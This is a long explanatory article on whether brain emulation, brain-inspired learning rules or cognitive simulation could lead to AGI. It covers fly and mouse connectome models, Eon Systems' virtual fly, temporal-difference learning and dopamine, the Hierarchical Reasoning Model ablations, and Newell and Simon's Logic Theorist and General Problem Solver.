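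Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system. They fixed the wiring of about 45,000 model neurons from partial connectomes, but they did not know other properties, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, so they trained the network to detect motion in film clips and let the training adjust the unknown values. The trained neurons reproduced known properties of the real ones, such as which direction of movement each type responds to most strongly, and the network depended heavily on correct wiring. This method can fill gaps in the data, but the modellers must already know what the circuit is for, and emulation was supposed to make that sort of knowledge unnecessary.

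### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 the American startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced it in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), claiming 91% accuracy in behaviour using only the connections, their strengths and signs, and the integrate-and-fire rule. But Shiu and colleagues had reported that 91% score in 2024 for their model, which then had no body. Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system worked but gave no accuracy figure for the fly in the video.

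Eon combined Shiu's brain model with NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had already published. The two exchange signals in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. For example, a leg touches sugar, or imaginary dust lands on the antennae. The program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads through the connectome.
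3. The program reads a small set of output neurons that Eon's team picked by hand. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and another, oDN1, controls forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Controllers in the body turn these signals into movements for the next 15 milliseconds. The movements change what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

The connectome model therefore influences which way the fly turns, how fast it goes and when it grooms or eats. The walking controller, rather than the connectome model, coordinates the six legs and keeps the fly from falling over. It had learned to do this by imitating the movements of real flies. In a living fly, circuits in the nerve cord turn the brain's signals into steps, but Eon's model has no nerve cord.

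Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that such a body can hide a brain model's mistakes. If the walking controller always keeps the legs in step, even a badly timed signal from the brain will produce normal walking. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that nobody could tell from the behaviour alone whether an emulation or a simple script was controlling the body. A script with four rules would produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, eat if there is food at the mouth, turn towards the side where the taste is stronger, and otherwise walk forward.

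Other virtual flies support this criticism. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies using an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies. In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington put a network based on the worm's connectome in control of a virtual fly's body. They trained additional networks to translate between the two, and the fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The researchers suggested that a randomly wired network might have done just as well, and one reviewer asked them to test this. Another reviewer pointed out that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. The worm experiment is not an exact parallel to Eon's work, because Eon chose its connections between brain and body by hand and did not train them in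 this way, but it does show that a lifelike walk is very weak evidence for the brain model behind it.

Eon Systems conceded much of this in its technical post. It compared its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, because someone can use those controls to predict what the car will do without modelling the engine. A real fly has more than a thousand such neurons, and they work in groups. Eon called the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. The simulation largely left out hunger, hormones and learning. The company also wrote that its results did not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

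Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised the company not to say that it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. In the same article, Andregg says the motor neurons are missing because nobody had scanned the fly's body. Shiu's original study, which compared individual neurons in the model with neurons in living flies, remains the stronger evidence. Even so, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

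### The mouse and the Human Brain Project

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is the cubic millimetre of visual cortex described earlier, about 0.2% of the whole. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the axons in that piece, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

Researchers began simulating rodent brains long before they had such maps. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and it eventually produced a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team did not know which neurons were connected in any actual rat, so they placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, joined them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the number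 matched measurements from real tissue. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this method produces a brain that is realistic only in a statistical sense. The model has a plausible number of connections, but it does not copy the wiring of any particular rat's brain.

The model's activity resembled recordings from animals, but that could not show that its mechanisms were right, because many different combinations of neuron and synapse properties can produce similar activity. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, matching output shows that a model is a good simulation, but more evidence is needed to show that it is an emulation.

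In 2009 Markram told a conference audience that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. The European Commission backed his Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over a decade. Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims. The project changed its leadership and moved towards building brain atlases, databases and computing tools for other researchers. It produced a good deal of useful infrastructure, but ended in 2023 without building a working copy of a human brain.

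Simulations have continued to grow. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes. The model represents each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, so it simulates electrical activity within cells as well as between them. One second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to compute, which is fast for such a detailed model.

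Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could fit on the same machine. He also warned that a model that runs on such a machine can still be incomplete or inaccurate. The simulated cortex cannot rewire its connections, lacks the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and receives only crude sensory input. Its builders used databases of cell types and of connections between regions, because nobody has mapped all the connections between neurons in a whole mouse cortex.

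### The human brain

In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published images of a thin slab of temporal cortex from a patient who was having surgery for epilepsy. It is the largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to see individual synapses. Its volume is about 1.05 cubic millimetres, slightly less than a millionth of a typical human brain's 1.2 million. The images take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Software identified about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, but the first release included only 104 cells that people had checked.

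Even so, researchers have already simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues ran one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated its wiring from scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across, each containing a very large number of neurons. They then tuned the model until its activity resembled scans of a person looking at pictures. Its predictions of people's emotional ratings of the pictures correlated moderately well with the real ratings (r = 0.655).

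Nobody would call that network generally intelligent. It has the right number of neurons, and each behaves roughly like a real one, but it lacks the detailed wiring that lets one person speak French and another play chess. The experiment is evidence against the idea that intelligence will appear once a simulation is big enough, but not against emulation, since Sandberg and Bostrom never expected a simulation with guessed connections to work.

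### Costs, computing needs and missing data

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, in 2025 dollars, that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The real cost with today's methods would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are large and their complicated shapes are hard to trace. In 2023, human proofreading made up more than 95% of the cost of such projects, but automatic tracing has since improved enough to bring the cost of proofreading closer to that of imaging. Storage is also a problem, because images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression.

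The computing needs depend heavily on how much detail a model includes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that in simple models of a mouse's neurons, each neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s (a FLOP/s is one arithmetic operation per second on decimal numbers) and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A mouse's 70 million neurons would therefore need roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes. A single top-end graphics processor in 2025 could do the arithmetic in real time but had only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be split among several, which would then spend much of their time exchanging signals. If human neurons had the same needs, a human brain's 86 billion would require between about 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory. The supercomputer Fugaku can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

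Those figures, which make a human emulation look almost feasible, are for neurons with at most a few compartments. More detailed models can need far more computation. At full speed, Fugaku would have used about 1.4 trillion operations per neuron for each simulated second of mouse cortex. That is an upper limit, since supercomputers rarely reach full speed, but it is about 350,000 times the highest figure for the simple models. Until someone finds the level of detail at which scale separation holds in a brain, any estimate of the computation needed for emulation could be wrong by a factor of thousands. How much computation it would take to match the brain's abilities by some other method is a separate question.

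A connectome leaves out data on cells and synapses that better computers would not supply. Researchers can record from living neurons to fill this gap, but they have never recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. They have reached about 80% in young zebrafish, with methods too slow to catch individual spikes, and about 1% in mice. Light scatters too much in a mouse's brain to show single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record a whole mammalian brain cell by cell. Modellers would therefore have to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine what it does, and apply what they learn to mammals.

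The lack of data on plasticity, the way synapses change with experience, may matter most for AGI. A scan captures a brain at one moment. If its synapses stayed fixed, the model might still react, recognise things and perhaps talk for a while, but it couldn't learn a trade or remember last week, and an AGI must be able to learn. A person's learning also depends on neuromodulators such as dopamine, which change how strongly an experience affects the synapses. Modellers would need to know the rules governing these processes, which a wiring diagram does not contain.

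### Does copying avoid the need to understand?

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation still requires some functional understanding of the brain, because researchers need theories to decide which data to collect and how to test the results. They also described a trade-off between understanding and computing power. Modeling whole brain regions would take little computing power, but researchers would need a deep understanding of what each region does. They could model single molecules using only basic mechanics, which physicists understand well, but this might take more computing power than anyone could ever build.

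In practice, modellers of the fly brain have relied heavily on what biologists already understood about it. Shiu and colleagues needed decades of earlier research on feeding to set the strength of a synapse, and they knew which neurons to watch because other biologists had worked out what those neurons do. Eon relied on similar research to choose its steering neurons. The McGovern Institute at MIT says emulation requires scientists both to map the brain's circuits and to understand their function.

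This is still less than a theory of intelligence. Researchers can measure how a synapse changes without knowing how a person thinks of a proof, and if the measurements were good enough, the copy might prove theorems that its makers could not follow. Engineers could test its intelligence by giving it problems to solve, without the neuron-by-neuron comparison with the original that the Carboncopies Foundation would require for an upload. But if the copy failed, someone would have to know enough about how a healthy brain works to find the cause. A human emulation that fell silent or had seizures might have the wrong receptors, the wrong learning rules or a few thousand badly traced axons.

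## Borrowing the brain's learning principles without copying its parts

Some researchers think the main thing AGI needs from the brain is the set of rules by which synapses change with experience, which a brain scan doesn't capture. In their view, the brain is generally intelligent because of how it learns. Once someone has worked out those rules, engineers could run them on ordinary chips, without neurons, hormones or a connectome. In Marr's terms, they would copy the brain's algorithm but implement it in different hardware.

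AI researchers have borrowed from neuroscience since the 1940s, so there is past work to judge this position by. In the best-known cases, they took a simple idea, left out most of the biology and added a lot of mathematics.

### The artificial neuron and the perceptron

Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) credits the first artificial neural network to Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician. Each neuron in their 1943 model is either on or off. It turns on when the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, and "or" if its threshold is one. McCulloch and Pitts kept the all-or-nothing firing of real neurons but ignored their chemistry and shape, and they fixed the connections in advance.

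Their paper also influenced the design of ordinary computers. It was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 49-page 1945 report on how to build a digital computer, according to *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. Ordinary computers therefore also owe something to brain science, though nobody would say that they work like brains.

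Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which he introduced in the late 1950s, could learn. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results and answers yes (1) if the total passes a threshold and no (0) otherwise. After each answer, the program adjusts every weight:

w ← w + η · (correct answer − given answer) · x

The number η sets how fast the perceptron learns. If the perceptron rejects a picture it should have accepted, the weights on the active inputs go up, making it more likely to accept that picture next time. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of these units cannot learn some very simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* notes that the perceptron's design did not last, but that AI still depends on its idea that a network learns by changing the strengths of its connections, as a brain changes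 its synapses.

Networks with several layers can learn the distinctions that the perceptron could not. Engineers took the idea of adjustable connections from biology, but they usually train these networks by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the error in the output and find how much each weight contributed to it. To do this literally, a brain would have to send precise error signals back through connections that matched the forward ones in strength. Neuroscientists have not found such an arrangement, though some think the brain does something that approximates backpropagation.

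### Convolution

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to light in one small part of the retina and stop firing when light lands just beside it. Many of these "simple cells" have a long, narrow responsive area, so each responds best to a bar or edge at a particular angle. Hubel and Wiesel later found "complex cells", which respond to such a bar anywhere within a larger area, and suggested that each one pools the signals of several simple cells. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network on this plan in 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a similar network, of the kind engineers call convolutional, to read handwritten digits.

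A convolutional network slides a small filter across an image to detect the same feature at every position. Suppose the filter covers 5 by 5 pixels and visits 784 positions. A brain would need at least one neuron per position, each with its own 25 synapses, so it would have to learn 19,600 synaptic strengths. The network learns 25 weights and reuses them at every position. A brain can't do this, because a synapse has no way to copy its strength to another synapse elsewhere in the cortex. LeCun's network combined a biological idea, small receptive fields arranged in layers, with two engineering ideas, weight sharing and backpropagation.

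Google researchers inadvertently tested the value of the biological idea in 2020. They cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer, the network design that Google introduced in 2017 and that most large language models (LLMs) now use. A transformer has very few built-in assumptions about which parts of an image belong together. When trained on about a million images, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with 300 million it did better. The structure Hubel and Wiesel found in the cat thus reduces the amount of data a network needs, but a network with enough data can work well without most of that structure.

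### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The closest match between an AI algorithm and the brain is in learning from reward. A reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it, so a chess player who wins on move 40 has to work out which earlier moves helped. In temporal-difference learning, a program learns to predict how much reward is still to come, and uses each new prediction to correct the one before instead of waiting for the final outcome.

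Let V(s) be the predicted future reward in situation s. When the program moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates an error, δ, and uses it to update its prediction:

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + α · δ

The error is positive if things turn out better than the program predicted and negative if they turn out worse. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the program learns.

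Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets some juice worth 1. The predictions V(light) and V(tone) both start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. On the first trial, nothing changes when the tone follows the light, because δ = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The juice is unexpected, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(tone) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone already predicts juice, so δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 when it sounds, which raises V(light) to 0.25. The juice then raises V(tone) to 0.75. The prediction moves backwards from the juice to the tone and then to the light.

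After many trials both predictions are close to 1, and the juice causes almost no error. The light still causes an error because the monkey can't tell when it will come on, so the monkey's prediction jumps from about 0 to 1. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz found this pattern when he recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned to expect juice after the signal, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and if no juice followed, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the time the juice was due. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained these results as a reward prediction error, the δ of the algorithm.

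Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the temporal-difference learning algorithm in the 1980s, before anyone connected it to dopamine. They drew on psychologists' theories of how animals learn to expect food after a signal. Neuroscientists later used the algorithm to explain the activity of dopamine neurons. AI research again came first when DeepMind found that game-playing programs do better if they learn a range of possible rewards and not just the average. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind and Harvard reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how optimistic their predictions are.

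The match is imperfect, since some dopamine neurons also respond to movement or to anything new. In 2022, Vijay Namboodiri's group in San Francisco argued that dopamine in mice fits a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its likely cause. Even so, this case is the best support for the middle position, because a short formula captures much of what a complicated set of cells seems to do, and it works without any dopamine. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM used it to train a program that played backgammon nearly as well as the best people. But the formula doesn't specify how to represent a situation so that experience of one position helps with another. Tesauro used a neural network trained by backpropagation for that.

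### NeuroAI and the two fields' separate paths

Most of these borrowed ideas are decades old, and some researchers think neuroscience has more to offer. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) call for large investments in NeuroAI, research that combines neuroscience and AI. They argue that the abilities to perceive, move and cope with a changing world evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while language and abstract reasoning evolved in very little time. AI had made far more progress on the recent abilities than on the old ones. By their argument, engineers who understood how animals manage the old ones would have done most of the work needed for human intelligence.

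"Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI" proposes measuring progress with an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like the living one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, for example, and an artificial squirrel to leap from tree to tree. To reach that goal, the paper recommends training people in both AI and neuroscience, building shared simulated environments for the tests and funding basic research on how neural circuits compute. The test looks only at behaviour, though, so an engineer who had never studied a beaver's brain could build an artificial beaver that passes. Passing would therefore show progress in AI, but not that neuroscience had contributed to it.

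Transformers fit this programme poorly. Earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they carried an internal state from one word to the next, roughly as a brain does. Transformers replaced them despite having, as The Transmitter points out, no such internal dynamics and no sense of time. In a podcast interview with The Transmitter (2024), Anthony Zador himself called transformers "almost a counter-example" to NeuroAI's successes. Daniel Yamins, who studies both brains and AI, told Stanford University that artificial systems can work well without modelling biological ones and that the two fields should be free to develop separately.

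In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, examines which papers in each field cite the other and reports a growing but narrow connection. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while AI researchers mostly take classical concepts from neuroscience, and the mechanisms of recent AI take "surprisingly little" from the brain. The Transmitter also published two replies. One argues that citations miss the influence of people who moved between the fields and took ideas with them. The other points to the rising number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience, and to design choices in current AI that resemble supposed features of the brain. However, resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because engineers and evolution may have reached the same solution separately, as the case of dopamine shows.

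David Sussillo, one of Zador's coauthors, has worked at Meta's Reality Labs and at Stanford. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), he describes how neuroscience and AI diverged from their common roots and discusses where they might still meet.

### Byrnes's argument for brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes a bolder claim than the NeuroAI researchers. He thinks the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections, and that this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. People with basically the same brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, though evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these. Byrnes infers that this versatility comes from a general way of learning rather than a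 collection of built-in skills.

A learning algorithm needs a goal. In Byrnes's account, the cortex learns how the world works and makes plans, while a separate and much older system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the drives that determine which outcomes feel worth planning for. This older system makes pain bad and food good, and he thinks it is also the ultimate source of social feelings such as the wish to impress friends. An AGI built this way would need drives, but they would not have to be human ones.

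Byrnes expects LLMs to fall short of AGI because they get most of their power from imitating what people have written. He argues that they do well on tasks with plenty of relevant text and struggle more as tasks move further from it. People, by contrast, built up mathematics over many generations with nobody to imitate. If an LLM tried to do this by repeatedly training on its own conclusions, Byrnes thinks it would eventually learn its own mistakes and become less capable. So he expects AGI to need the cortex's algorithm or something equivalent, which he thinks would run on very little hardware. He says someone might reinvent the algorithm without studying brains.

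Some evidence suggests that the cortex is flexible enough for this. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT described ferrets in which surgery soon after birth had rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and the ferrets could see with the rewired area. But it was less orderly than normal visual cortex, and cortical areas also differ in structure. The layer that receives signals from the senses, for example, is thick in visual cortex and thin in the area that controls movement. Byrnes says only that the cortex is "more or less" uniform, and it is unclear how much variation his argument allows.

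Byrnes also argues that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to about 750 megabytes. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so the genome holds less than one bit for every 10,000 of them. Evolution therefore cannot have specified the synapses one by one, and compact rules of growth and learning must determine most of them. But 750 megabytes is a loose limit, with room for hundreds of specialised mechanisms as well as a general one, and the code that trains an LLM can fit in far less.

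Some critics think that LLMs already do roughly what the cortex does, since both build a model of the world by predicting what comes next. On this view, LLMs lack something more like the brain's systems for motivation and choosing actions, and AGI might be an LLM with some additions. Others observe that several different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, and take this as a sign that scale matters more than the exact algorithm. Byrnes could answer that these designs all share the same limitation. He would have more trouble answering the point that companies now also train LLMs by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. A model trained this way can find solutions that nobody has written down, so it isn't limited by human text, at least where a computer can check the result.

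In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes withdrew his claim that LLMs would plateau. He now thought "plateau" was the wrong word, since chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming AGI. His revised claim is that LLMs will never be as capable as a human brain in some respects. He admitted that what they could already do would probably have surprised him if he had been made to predict it. The new claim is harder to refute, because LLMs could improve at almost everything without contradicting it. But an LLM would show that he was wrong if it met his own example of AGI by founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

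### A test of a brain-inspired design

Researchers have tested whether a brain-inspired feature explains the success of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) that a network with only 27 million parameters (adjustable weights), trained on about 1,000 examples, could solve hard Sudoku puzzles and navigate large mazes. It also scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

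Wang and colleagues credited the network's structure, which they modelled on how the brain processes information at several levels and speeds. A slow module sets the general plan and a fast one works out the details, and they take turns updating a shared internal state until they produce an answer. An outer loop then either accepts the answer or sends it back through both modules.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that are not available online. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which the foundation found impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A team led by Konstantin Schürholt then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. They replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept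 the rest. Without tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and with a single pass of the outer loop the two performed equally well. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the difference.

The outer loop mattered much more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one pass to answer.

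HRM's training also made the result look more general than it was. When answering a puzzle, the model receives the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, but not the example pairs. It learned from those examples during training what to do for each code, so it can't be used on a puzzle whose code is new to it. When Schürholt's team trained it only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%. HRM had mostly learned a separate rule for each test puzzle, and training on other puzzles had helped little.

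Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau later simplified the design to one tiny network that repeatedly improves its own answer. This Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that it also relies on puzzle codes and gains about 11 points from voting among its answers to altered copies of each puzzle. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) concludes from such analyses that HRM's gains may come largely from recurrence, the repeated use of the same network, rather than from its hierarchy.

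People have long known that repeating a step can improve an answer, so recurrence isn't unique to the brain, though Wang and colleagues could reply that the brain is recurrent too, since the cortex is full of feedback connections. In the first century, Heron of Alexandria described how to find a square root by repeatedly correcting a guess. ARC Prize compares HRM's outer loop to the Universal Transformer, an earlier network that also refined its answers in a loop.

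### How to tell a borrowed principle from ordinary engineering

The fact that the brain inspired a design doesn't show that the borrowed feature is why the design works. To show that, researchers would have to replace the feature with a plain alternative and give both versions the same data, computation and tuning. Schürholt's team came close, but their two networks had different computing budgets despite being the same size. A scrambled version of the feature is also a useful control. If a network wired like a fly's visual system outperforms one with the same number of random connections, the pattern of wiring probably contributes to its performance.

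The borrowed principle also has to be specific. "Process information at several speeds" is too general, because it describes a company as well as a brain, and engineers might have tried it without studying the brain. The temporal-difference rule predicts when an error signal should rise or fall and by how much, so Schultz's dopamine recordings could have contradicted it. Their close match with the rule is good evidence that a brain and a program use similar principles, though other principles might also work.

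Nobody can yet run these tests on Byrnes's proposal, because nobody has written down the cortex's algorithm. Suppose someone did, and a program using it learned a new trade from a few months of practice, while a transformer with the same experience and computing power could not. That would be strong evidence that the brain had something engineers had missed. But the test would compare the program only with a transformer, and a third design might learn the trade just as quickly.

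## Programs that reproduce the steps of human problem solving

Cognitive simulation copies the steps of a person's thinking rather than the brain's parts or learning rules. It began in the mid-1950s with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. In the terms Marr later introduced, they wanted to find the mind's algorithm and did not study its hardware.

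Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, proposed that a program can be a theory of how someone thinks. Such a theory consists of memories that hold symbols, simple operations on those symbols, and exact rules for combining the operations. Running the program shows what the theory predicts, much as solving an equation shows what a physical theory predicts about an electrical circuit. At the level they were describing, they wrote, problem solving "has nothing specifically 'neural' about it", so a brain and a computer could both carry out the same program. They said they were not comparing relays with synapses, and they left the question of how neurons carry out the program to another theory.

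### The Logic Theorist

Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. They chose logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, according to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992). The program produced its first proof in August 1956.

The program usually worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. Suppose it has to prove "p implies p", and already has the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)". It first looks for an axiom or theorem that would become "p implies p" if it replaced some of the letters, and finds none. Next it looks for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", because it would then only have to prove A. It finds one, but A is just p, which can't be proved. Finally it tries to build a chain. It already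 has the theorem that p implies (p or p), so it only needs to show that (p or p) implies p, which is an axiom.

The program relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often save work but don't guarantee a solution. Before trying a substitution, for example, it compared rough descriptions of the formulas, such as how many different letters each contained. As a result, it tried substitutions in only about a tenth of the theorems in its memory.

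Newell and colleagues gave the program the axioms of *Principia* and then the first 52 theorems of its second chapter, in order. Whenever the program proved a theorem, it stored the result for later use. It proved 38 of the 52, about half of them in less than a minute each, on a computer that did about 15,000 operations a second. The researchers then erased the theorems it had proved and gave it Theorem 2.12 again. It had first proved this in about ten seconds, but now it failed. When they gave it one earlier theorem as a hint, it found a proof in 15 minutes, which took three steps instead of the original one. A student who had skipped the earlier exercises might get stuck in the same place, and the same hint might help.

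More knowledge could also slow the program down. It took about 15 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 with only the axioms and one other theorem, but about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems, because they led it to try so many approaches that failed. Psychologists had found that experience with earlier problems can mislead people too.

Newell and colleagues also considered a program that would search through every possible proof. They estimated that their best version would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. So the Logic Theorist owed its success to selective search rather than the computer's speed.

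The resemblance to people was loose, however. Almost any program that reuses its results will do better with more of them, and any program that tries things in a fixed order can waste time on the wrong ones. The three had also built the program to prove theorems, without fitting it to data about people, because they believed it could succeed only by using many of the processes that people use. They knew the standard warning that two systems can do the same thing in different ways, but replied that a working set of mechanisms is strong evidence for a theory when no rival theory has one. That reply weakened once people had written theorem provers with other designs.

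In *Human Problem Solving*, a review of the theory as it stood in 1970, Simon and Newell admitted that the claim that the program explained the human process had "rested on slender evidence". They wrote that a program explains how people solve problems only to the extent that it finds its solutions by the same processes.

### Protocol analysis

To find out what those processes are, Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they worked. They treated the remarks as behaviour to explain, like answers on a test, and did not ask people for theories about their own minds. Researchers call the record of such a session a protocol.

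Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a researcher turns a protocol into a model of the person. The researcher divides the transcript into remarks on single topics, then works out from each remark what the person knew at that moment and what they did to learn more. These states of knowledge form a graph of the person's path through the problem, including where they backed up. The researcher also writes a set of if-then rules meant to generate the same path. For example, one rule for an arithmetic puzzle is roughly that if the solver learns which digit a letter stands for, they find a column containing that letter and work on it. The researcher then compares the graph with a trace of what the rules do to see where the model goes wrong. Waterman and Newell called the method as then practised "an informal art" and were trying to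 automate it partly to make it more objective.

### The General Problem Solver

When Newell and Simon compared the Logic Theorist with protocols of people doing logic problems, they found that people considered the goal more than the program did when choosing steps. In 1957 they and Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which used means-ends analysis to choose steps with the goal in mind. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked out the most important difference, and chose an action that would reduce it. If GPS couldn't yet carry out that action, it set a new goal of making the action possible and applied the same method to that goal.

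Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate the method with someone in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference between the traveller's situation and the goal is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, which a flight would reduce. The traveller can't board a plane yet because they aren't at the airport and don't have a ticket. Getting to the airport therefore becomes a new goal, with a difference of a few miles, which a taxi would reduce. The taxi may require cash, so getting cash becomes another goal, and so on until there is something the traveller can do at once, such as walking to the door.

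In *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961), Newell and Simon compared the program with a student working on the same logic problem. The student had a list of rules for changing one string of symbols into another, and had to turn

(R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q)

into

~(~Q · P)

Here ~ means "not", the dot means "and", and the horseshoe ⊃ means "implies". Another symbol, ∨, means "or". Three of the rules matter for the comparison:

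- Rule 6 turns A ⊃ B into ~A ∨ B, or the other way round.
- Rule 7 turns (A ∨ B) · (A ∨ C) into A ∨ (B · C), or the other way round.
- Rule 8 keeps one half of A · B and throws the other away.

The starting string contains R and the target does not, so GPS's first goal was to remove R. The table shows GPS's next steps alongside what the student said.

| GPS | The student |
|---|---|
| Uses rule 8 to keep the left half, and rejects the result because it lacks Q. Does the same with the right half, which lacks P. | Considers rule 8, then decides against it because it would lose either the P or the Q. |
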